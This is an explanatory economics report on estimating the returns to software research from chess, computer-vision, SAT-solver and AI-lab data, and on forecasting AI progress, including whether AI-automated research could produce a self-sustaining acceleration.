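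They tried the method on the data behind the best-known estimate from outside software. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured the output of American research by total factor productivity, the Solow residual for the whole economy. It measured the input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Assuming λ = 1, it found an r of about 0.32. On the same data for 1948 to 2014, dividing growth rates gives 0.27 and maximum likelihood gives 0.25.

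If λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. At r = 0.25, that is 16 times as much, so the returns to research diminish steeply.

The three figures agree, but the data support them only weakly. Productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three. The estimate of β is 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and a statistical test can't reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), so the data alone don't establish that hiring more researchers raised productivity. Most people have other good reasons to think research matters, but anyone who uses the 0.25 or the 0.32 is relying on those reasons as well as on the data.

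### The chess engine with the best records

Few software projects have good records of both effort and progress, but Stockfish, an open-source chess program, does. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and they know how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used that relationship to convert rating gains into gains in efficiency, A, with 99 Elo points counting as a doubling. This gave them 255 measurements of A from 2013 onwards. They measured the input as the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

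Maximum likelihood gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error above this estimate of r, so the data don't exclude it.

The evidence that effort matters is stronger here than for the American economy (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, which was about 16 times as probable under the model as under one that ignored effort. That advantage is modest, and they chose the 80 percent cut so that the fitted data would include a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

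Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of r = 0.83. At that r, 23 percent growth in tests can sustain only 19 percent growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so its growth should have been slowing, by about 16 percent a year. But because both λ and the growth of effort were small, the gap in doubling times would halve only every eight years, and a decade of data wasn't long enough for the ratio to settle.

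The ratio should be less misleading for AI labs, whose research effort grows much faster. If λ is 0.5 and effort triples every year, the gap halves in 15 months, as in the invented example. This gives forecasters who have nothing better some reason to use the ratio, provided that λ isn't far below 0.5 and nothing else disturbs the trend.

The chess estimate is also hard to interpret because its measure of input includes experiments but not the developers who thought of the changes. If AI research depends more on good ideas than on the number of tests, chess may be a poor guide to it.

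### Estimates from a single growth rate

For other kinds of software, often the only available figure is an average rate of progress over ten or twenty years, which is too little data for regression or maximum likelihood. A Bayesian estimate can work with this little data because it starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before looking at the data, and narrows it with whatever data exist.

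Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior, with a 90 percent chance that r was between 0.027 and 37.5. They then updated on one growth rate in each of four fields. For each field, they measured the input as the number of different people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Output measure and its doubling time | Median r | 90 percent interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
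| Computer vision | Compute needed for training, 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed for training, 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Efficiency of solving logic problems, 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of solving optimization problems, 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

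SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, improved much more slowly than computer vision but have the highest r because few people joined the field. The ratio implies that the number of authors grew by about 9 percent a year, while in computer vision it nearly doubled every year.

The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers also rests on weaker evidence than the other output figures. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance. The only interval in the table entirely above 1 therefore depends on an assumed rate of progress.

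Even the computer vision estimate depends on whose measure of output is used. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Using 16 months instead of 9, with the same growth in authors, lowers the ratio from 1.45 to 0.82. The two measures cover different periods, so the comparison isn't clean, but the change moves the ratio below the threshold of 1.

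The intervals don't account for such doubts. They measure how uncertain r is if the model, the input and the output are all right, and a single data point can't test any of these assumptions. The estimates also depend on the prior. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a time scale for it, and with the one they chose, the method attributes slow progress partly to diminishing returns. That may be one reason why every median is below the corresponding ratio.

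Forecasters disagree about which field's data to use for AI. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, because chess has the best data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies mostly on computer vision, because it is closest to present AI research. This choice explains much of the disagreement about whether r exceeds 1. Chess has better data but is less like present AI research, and neither field seems clearly the better choice.

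### Estimates for AI research

Forethought puts r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. It starts from 1.4 for computer vision and mentions a preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI that found r to be as high or higher for language models. It then raises the estimate to account for two kinds of progress missing from the vision data. Gains from post-training multiply the gains from better pretraining, which might increase r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might plausibly double it again. Applying both adjustments in full would give 5.6, so Forethought's range already discounts them.

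Forethought also looks at algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent, which suggests an r of about 4 (3.6 using logarithms). Forethought advises treating this estimate with great caution. Another reason for caution is that close to half of the algorithm classes had hardly improved, so a class slightly below the median would have had an r near zero.

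All these figures come from decades in which computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, researchers could run fewer experiments and would no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of computing allows. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2. The size of the reduction is a guess, but some reduction is surely right.

Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so the two definitions agree. They differ when effort is flat. In the fitted chess model, doubling the cumulative number of tests by testing at the same pace for twice as many years would eventually give 2.1 doublings of efficiency, while doubling it by running twice as many tests per day over the same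 years would give only 0.83. Using one paper's value of r in another therefore requires checking which doubling it refers to.

The most recent calibration is also the simplest. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues took the standard estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assumed that research effort also triples, since staff and computing capacity had both grown about threefold a year. Then

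$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

They call the calibration very rough, and the estimate is sensitive to small changes in either growth rate. In the table below, only the 1.0 in the middle is their estimate. The other values come from repeating the calculation with different growth rates.

| Yearly growth of A | Effort grows 2-fold | Effort grows 3-fold | Effort grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
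| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

None of these growth rates is implausible. The 2.5-fold rate is for progress towards GPT-2's level of performance, and 10-fold is Ho's best guess for all of training. So r = 1 is better read as the middle of a wide range than as a finding that AI research is exactly at the threshold.

The periods don't match either, because the threefold gain in efficiency is an average for 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in 2022. If effort grew only twofold a year during most of the earlier period, the estimate becomes 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the inference that labs now use for research, because nobody outside the labs knows its share of spending. They argue that this matters little for a rate of progress estimated in 2024, before coding agents became common. The omission is reasonable for the past, but it means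 the calibration doesn't describe the labs today.

### What better statistics would not fix

Even with a perfect series for A, the estimate of r would depend on whose effort is counted. The threefold gain comes from models by many developers, but the staff figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the field's A triples every year while one lab's effort triples and the whole field's effort grows 1.5-fold. Dividing the log growth of A by the log growth of the lab's effort gives an r of 1, while using the field's effort gives 2.7.

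The difference matters for estimating the return on additional research spending. If a lab does a tenth of the field's research and everyone shares their findings, doubling its effort raises the field's effort by 10 percent. With r = 1, the field's A ends up 10 percent higher than it would have been, instead of twice as high. Secrecy makes the lab's own gain larger than this, but no estimate of r measures how much larger.

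Choosing the right input is hard in other fields too. Bloom and his coauthors wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because so many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, and so gives a lower r. Counting researchers can also overstate the growth of effort if later recruits are less productive than earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no measure of effort predicts progress better than leaving effort out, so the data often can't be used to choose the best measure.

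AI labs have also expanded their staff and their computing at similar rates, so the historical record can't show how much each contributed to progress. Suppose r is 1, so that doubling both inputs doubles A. If staff account for 30 percent of research effort, a lab that doubles its staff but not its chips gets about 0.3 doublings of A, a gain of 23 percent. If progress came entirely from chips, the lab gains nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two inputs using changes in their prices and got contradictory answers. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean that software progress depends on hardware progress.

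Progress may also increase effort, because promising research attracts staff and chips. If a breakthrough attracts funding that arrives just as its easy follow-ups appear, a regression will overestimate λ, because some of the progress that coincides with the funding would have happened anyway. The estimate can also be too low if managers assign extra people to projects that are stuck.

Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess and found none suitable. For AI labs, an unexpected delay in connecting a data centre to the power grid might work, since it reduces the number of experiments a lab can run for reasons unrelated to how promising those experiments are. But to use it, an outsider would need to know what the lab discovered during the delay.

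Finally, r may change over time. Forethought notes that it has to reach zero if software ever approaches the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, though nobody knows how far away that limit is. Some parts of AI research, such as optimization for particular hardware, are close to their limits. A ten-year average hides such changes. If r fell steadily from 2 to 1 over a decade, the average of 1.5 would be too high for planning the next year's research.

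### Experiments and disclosures

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Ho and Whitfill argued that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. An experiment removes reverse causation because the experimenter decides who gets the resources. It can also vary staff and compute separately, which labs seldom do otherwise.

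The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could measure both λ and how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. Some teams would get twice as much labour and compute as the others, and all would start from the same training recipe. If the teams with double the resources made 1.41 times as much progress, measured by the increase in log A, λ would be 0.5.

Calculating r also requires β, whose effect appears only as know-how accumulates. One could estimate β by giving equally good teams different starting points. Suppose one team starts from an old recipe and improves its efficiency by 60 percent in a month, while another starts from a recipe that is already 100 times as efficient and improves it by 20 percent in the same time. Then β is about 0.21, and with λ = 0.5, r is 2.4.

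The first group already knows what researchers discovered after the old recipe, so it would rediscover the later improvements too easily. This would make β look too high and r too low. AI agents would have the same advantage unless their training data stopped before those discoveries. Small experiments may also miss methods that help only in large runs.

The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be cheaper. It asks about doubling staff and compute together, which would give λ directly. If managers expect 1.5 times the progress, λ is 0.58. But few managers have seen one input double while everything else stayed the same, and they have an interest in saying a bigger budget would help. Their answers would be more convincing if a lab recorded them before an expansion and compared them with the actual change in progress.

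Cunningham and colleagues also list data that labs could publish without running experiments. For the growth of A, they ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training, and for efficiency measured at several scales. For research effort, they ask for staff numbers by seniority and role, spending on experiments and on inference over time, and total yearly R&D spending with a price index that the lab builds itself.

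Figures for progress and effort from the same lab over the same years would remove the mismatch of periods in the present calibration. They would not separate λ from β if both series kept rising together. At the correlation found in the American productivity data, 24 monthly observations provide little more information than one uncorrelated observation. If a lab's effort rose and fell enough to lower the correlation to 0.5, the same 24 months would provide as much information as 18 uncorrelated observations. Monthly records that include pauses, chip shortages and sudden expansions could therefore be more useful than a longer run of smooth yearly totals.

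## Forecasting progress from planned research inputs

With an estimate of r, a forecaster can predict how good a lab's models will be from its plans for staff and chips. The calculation treats those plans as fixed and leaves out, for now, any research effort that better AI systems may add.

The forecaster projects the growth of research effort R and training compute T, then multiplies the log growth of R by r to get the log growth of algorithmic efficiency, A. Multiplying A by T gives effective compute, from which the forecaster predicts a benchmark score using the past relationship between the two.

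Suppose R triples and T quadruples every year, and r = 1. A also triples every year, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, so the forecast gain is 16 points a year. The measured gain since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

However, a conversion from effective compute to score that fits today's models may not hold for the next kind. Epoch AI finds that the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 points a year. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year for models both with and without reasoning, a tenfold increase raised the score by 13 points with reasoning and by less than 6 without it.

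### A slowdown worked through

In a scenario with tighter funding, research effort and training compute each grow 1.5-fold a year, instead of threefold and fourfold. In the long run A also grows 1.5-fold a year, so the yearly growth of effective compute falls from 12-fold to 2.25-fold. A 2.25-fold increase is worth about 5 ECI points.

Reaching that rate takes years. When the budget stops tripling, the lab keeps all its researchers and chips, so at first it makes discoveries at the same pace. Growth in A slows only as the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the lab's research effort. In this example, growth in training compute slows immediately, so much of the overall slowdown comes in the first year.

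| Period | Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of effective compute | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3-fold | 12-fold | 16 |
| First year | 2.4- to 2.6-fold | 3.5- to 3.9-fold | 8 to 9 |
| Second year | 1.9- to 2.1-fold | 2.8- to 3.2-fold | 7 to 8 |
| Third year | 1.7- to 1.9-fold | 2.5- to 2.9-fold | 6 to 7 |
| Long run | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 5 |

The lower figures assume λ = β = 1 and the higher ones λ = β = 0.5. Over the first three years, the ECI rises by 21 to 23 points. Applying the long-run rate from the first day would give a forecast of 16 points, and ignoring the slowdown would give 49.

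### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied a similar recipe to METR's 50 percent time horizon. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to research. In other words, a shortage of researchers never holds progress back, and AI researchers couldn't speed it up without more chips. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. If experimental and training compute both grow at the rate g_C, the horizon grows at the rate

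$$g_Y = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of bigger training runs, and r for the better methods that come from more experiments. The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly steady rates until 2025, which suggests that γ(1 + r) was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

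To check γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so differences in their horizons should come mostly from compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, across about four orders of magnitude. They estimate γ at 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. But they don't consider the evidence decisive. They inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

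With this γ, the 12-fold yearly growth in the worked example doubles the horizon about every 7 months, the same as METR's trend for 2019–2025. At 2.25-fold yearly growth, doubling takes about 23 months.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, a model that can complete month-long tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

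These delays could be too short. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the benefit of extra compute shrinks with scale, as it may, given the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

They could also be too long. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The model's treatment of timing may matter more. It leaves out A's gradual adjustment because A approaches its long-run growth rate within months when inputs grow quickly. According to the paper, this adjustment takes slightly longer in a slowdown. But if compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gap between A's doubling time and its long-run value takes 1.7 years to halve with λ = 1, and 3.4 years with λ = 0.5. Progress would therefore slow later than the model predicts.

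A bigger problem is that the horizon's growth hasn't been steady. According to Epoch AI, it sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. OpenAI's computing capacity grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the change, and the proportional rule may already have failed once.

### A chess estimate in a model of the economy

Some much larger models also use published estimates of research returns, which are harder to notice there. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI automates work, raises output and pays for more investment. Its equation for software progress is the growth equation for A, with research spending in dollars in place of R.

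The model therefore needs an exponent for dollars. Its documentation starts with Erdil and colleagues' λ of about 0.4 for Stockfish and multiplies it by 0.35, on the assumption that a 1 percent increase in spending raises research labour by 0.35 percent. The resulting exponent is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of efficiency by only 10 percent.

The 0.14 that the documentation calls the "returns to scale" corresponds to λ, not r. The long-run return also depends on β. *GATE* sets β at 0.32 by dividing 0.4 by 1.25, a rough figure for r across several kinds of software. Each doubling of spending therefore yields 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, doublings of efficiency. If research spending triples every year, efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year in the long run, compared with threefold in the recipe with r = 1.

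Using the chess figure this way requires several assumptions:

- Extra researchers run into diminishing returns at the same rate as extra chess tests. The documentation describes 0.4 as a return to human labour, although it comes from counts of tests.
- AI research responds to effort as work on a chess program does. The model even uses 0.14 for research on chips.
- Money buys little extra research. The documentation gives no source for the 0.35. It might suit a field where higher budgets mostly raise salaries, but AI labs spend much of their money on computing that gets cheaper every year. With a value of 1, the long-run return would be 1.25 instead of 0.44.
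- A λ from one program can go with an r from several fields. Stockfish's own β of 0.48 would give a long-run return of 0.29.

The documentation says the default of 0.35 is anchored only "weakly" to the chess result, and users can change it. But most people who run the model will probably keep it, so this unsourced number has a large effect on their forecasts.

The model also has a ceiling on efficiency, by default 10,000 times the 2025 level. The growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so a 100-fold gain halves it, other things equal. At threefold growth a year, a 100-fold gain takes about four years. The documentation describes the ceiling as highly speculative, but it would affect forecasts for the early 2030s.

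### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All these forecasts depend on what happens to spending and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20 percent, if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have over 80 percent within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales now do, they will pass 80 percent within three years.

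After that, the leading labs can't grow much faster than the industry. Quadrupling every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Limits on borrowing seem less likely to stop the labs soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a project announced when the company's yearly revenue was below $9 billion. But Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guarantees $30 billion of this debt, and Google partly backs the loans for the buildings. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt has no guarantee, and its interest rate is 8.5 percent, compared with 5.75 percent for most of the guaranteed debt. The loans are at least as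 much evidence that lenders trust Broadcom and Google as that they trust Anthropic.

Eventually revenue has to cover the payments. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If it tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. Growth must slow before then, unless AI transforms the economy. It may have slowed a little already, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

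Time also limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of a lab's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Labs have also increased training compute by making each training run about 1.4 times as long every year. Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile at about nine months per run, which labs may reach around 2027. If T had been growing fourfold a year, it would then grow 2.9-fold a year unless labs added chips faster.

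Given the evidence, a fall to 1.5-fold growth within the next year or two looks unlikely. A milder slowdown by about 2030 seems more plausible. If r = 1 and R and T both grow 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 6.25-fold a year, and the ECI would gain about 12 points a year instead of 16.

### How trend lines and expert panels have done

A forecaster can instead ignore research inputs and extrapolate the trend in past scores. Over short periods this has worked well. GPT-5.2 Pro had an ECI of 155.1 in December 2025. Epoch AI estimated from data up to that month that scores were rising by 15 points a year, which implied a score of 166 for the best model in early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that week, scored 166 according to Epoch AI. By November the same trend implied about 169, and the record was 174. Epoch AI's change of method may account for part of the difference.

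However, the forecast depends heavily on the starting date. Before April 2024 the index was rising by about 8 points a year. Extending that line from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in that month gives 147 for September 2026, which is 19 points too low, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The faster growth roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which no one could have predicted from the older scores.

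Forecasts that extend spending and revenue trends also have a mixed record. Mantell and Stewart report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth and found that the company could overtake OpenAI by mid-year, though it warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI, but the extrapolation was still too low. Tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion would have brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to about $34 billion by the end of July, but it reportedly reached $65 billion.

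Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey in which the panel forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI learned that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

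FRI concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It had earlier found the same for both experts and superforecasters on three other benchmarks. The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. But forecasts missed in a similar way on all four benchmarks, so bad luck on a small test probably doesn't explain them all.

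### When inputs change course

As long as research inputs grow steadily, a model based on them has little advantage over a trend line. The model also predicts a straight line, and forecasters usually choose r so that it reproduces past progress. The model's additional steps mainly add room for error.

The model should do better once input growth changes a lot. In the worked slowdown, the old trend overestimates three years of progress by 26 to 28 ECI points. The forecaster can avoid most of that error without knowing r precisely. For any r between 0.5 and 2, effective compute grows 1.8- to 3.4-fold a year in the long run, far below 12-fold.

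A model based on research inputs wouldn't have predicted the acceleration of 2024 if the cause was a new way of training models rather than a sudden increase in compute or staff. Such a model also adds little to forecasts of the next year or so, because labs have already ordered many of the chips and started building the data centres. Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast stays close to the old trend until about 2028, so its central prediction is still untested.

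Until then, the model can at least help check other forecasts. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists predicted METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability, which was 1.5 hours when they answered in spring 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. These figures imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months during 2026 and then takes nearly three years to double again. The median superforecaster's date for 8 hours was 2028.

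The experts' figures fit Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule only if the growth of compute falls from fourfold a year to about 1.3-fold almost immediately after 2026. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believes both. Even Epoch AI's delayed date for a trillion-dollar cluster implies that spending on compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year on average, and each dollar will buy more computing as chips improve. The projected limits on compute therefore aren't enough to explain such a sharp slowdown, though the experts may have other reasons to expect one.

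## Forecasting progress when AI does part of the research

Forecasts based on a lab's planned staff and chips leave out the research that its own AI systems do. Whitfill and Wu give the early example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found algorithmic changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Better models can do more research, which leads to further improvements. To include this feedback loop, a forecaster has to estimate how much each improvement adds to research effort.

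### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress can speed up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, only if the feedback loop from better AI to faster research is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation of research doesn't guarantee this. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, a fully automated lab makes slower and slower progress. An intelligence explosion therefore isn't certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

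The growth equation for algorithmic efficiency implies that progress accelerates when r, multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort that follows a 1 percent rise in A, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues split that response into two steps. With staff and chips fixed, a 1 percent rise in A raises AI capability by ε_C percent, and each percent of extra capability raises research effort by ε_R percent. The condition becomes

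$$r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate ε_C at about 6.5, so a 1 percent rise in A raises the ECI by about 0.065 points.

They have almost no direct evidence on ε_R, but to meet the condition it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per ECI point (17 percent when converted exactly from logarithms). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

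For comparison, they consider the period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If that is right, productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9 percent, per point. Meeting the threshold over all 16 points would have required a 12-fold gain.

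A loop below the threshold can still change a forecast a lot. Suppose a lab permanently adds 1 percent to its research effort by hiring people and buying chips. With r = 1, A ends up 1 percent higher in the long run. At 9 percent per point, the better models then add 0.56 percent to research effort, then a further 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 percent. The loop would therefore more than double the long-run effect of outside inputs, even though progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

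### How easily the verdict changes

The threshold depends heavily on r. The table repeats the calculation for different rates of efficiency growth, keeping the assumption that research effort triples every year. Only the middle row uses Cunningham and colleagues' calibration.

| Yearly growth of A | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent | 19-fold |
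| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent | 12-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent | 3.2-fold |

If A grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training, the reported fourfold uplift is enough, which reverses the conclusion. A twofold uplift, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, is only 4 percent per point and is not enough in any row of the table.

The tenfold row also conflicts with the observed growth in the ECI. If A grows tenfold and training compute fourfold, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. At 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm, the ECI should rise by 24 points a year, but the frontier has gained only 14. Lowering ε_C to 3.8 removes the discrepancy, and the threshold then returns to about 13 percent. If training compute has hardly grown lately, ε_C is about 6 and the threshold is about 8 percent, just below the 9 percent implied by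 the engineers' answers. Whether that 9 percent exceeds the threshold therefore depends partly on how much of the recent progress came from compute, and labs have published little about that since 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that uplift on human tasks is larger than the resulting gain in research effort, because labour is only one input. If staff account for 30 percent of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. That increase is less than 3 percent per ECI point.

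However, the 9 percent is an average, and the benefit of each extra point has probably been growing. Suppose AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but the latest gains would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

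They also suggest a way to estimate ε_R without surveys. Older research on trading training compute against inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If inference makes up 10 percent of research spending, each point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Even at the upper estimate, inference would have to make up about half of research spending for each point to add 15 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies that used different tasks, but a lab could apply the method with figures it already has. The result could change quickly, given the 100-fold rise in coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute.

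### What labs measure in themselves

Surveys and internal statistics give very different impressions of how much AI has sped up research. In METR's survey, published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

These figures can all be accurate. If an engineer who spends a quarter of the day coding starts to code four times as fast, the day's work takes 19 percent less time, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The eightfold rise in merged code may include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

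Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used its own models for the ratings and has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores.

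A share this size implies a fairly small speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work without taking up staff time, people could spend all their time on the other 74 percent and finish everything 1.35 times as fast. If staff again account for 30 percent of research effort, total effort rises by only 9 percent. The true effect could be larger if Claude does its share of the work far more often or better than people did, but the index doesn't measure that.

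### After full automation

Forethought argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, there could be a "software intelligence explosion", an acceleration in progress on a fixed stock of chips. Its argument starts from the claim that, soon after building such systems, a lab could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today, which would make progress much faster.

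Progress would then keep accelerating only if research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If doubling A doubles their number, this condition becomes r > 1. Forethought's estimates of r for AI software are mostly above 1, so it concludes that an explosion is plausible and that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months.

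Forethought assumes that the efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them grow at the same rate. It estimates that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months, leaving out improvements in post-training. The price of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, but this was partly due to cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chose a doubling time between these two figures, 6 months, for both kinds of efficiency, which is reasonable but only a guess.

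An example shows how much depends on r. Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes one month and λ is 0.5.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 percent longer | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 6 percent shorter | 8 months |
| 2 | 16 percent shorter | 5 months |

Progress slows down in the first row, but A still rises 1,000-fold in little more than a year. For the first few doublings, then, the size of the initial jump in speed matters at least as much as whether r is above 1. If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every time in the last column would be twelve times as long.

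### Fixed chips and slow training runs

The initial jump could be much smaller than the increase in the number of researchers, because the AI researchers would all share the same chips for experiments. If labour accounts for 30 percent of research effort, 100 times as much labour raises effort only fourfold. With λ = 0.5, the speed of progress then doubles.

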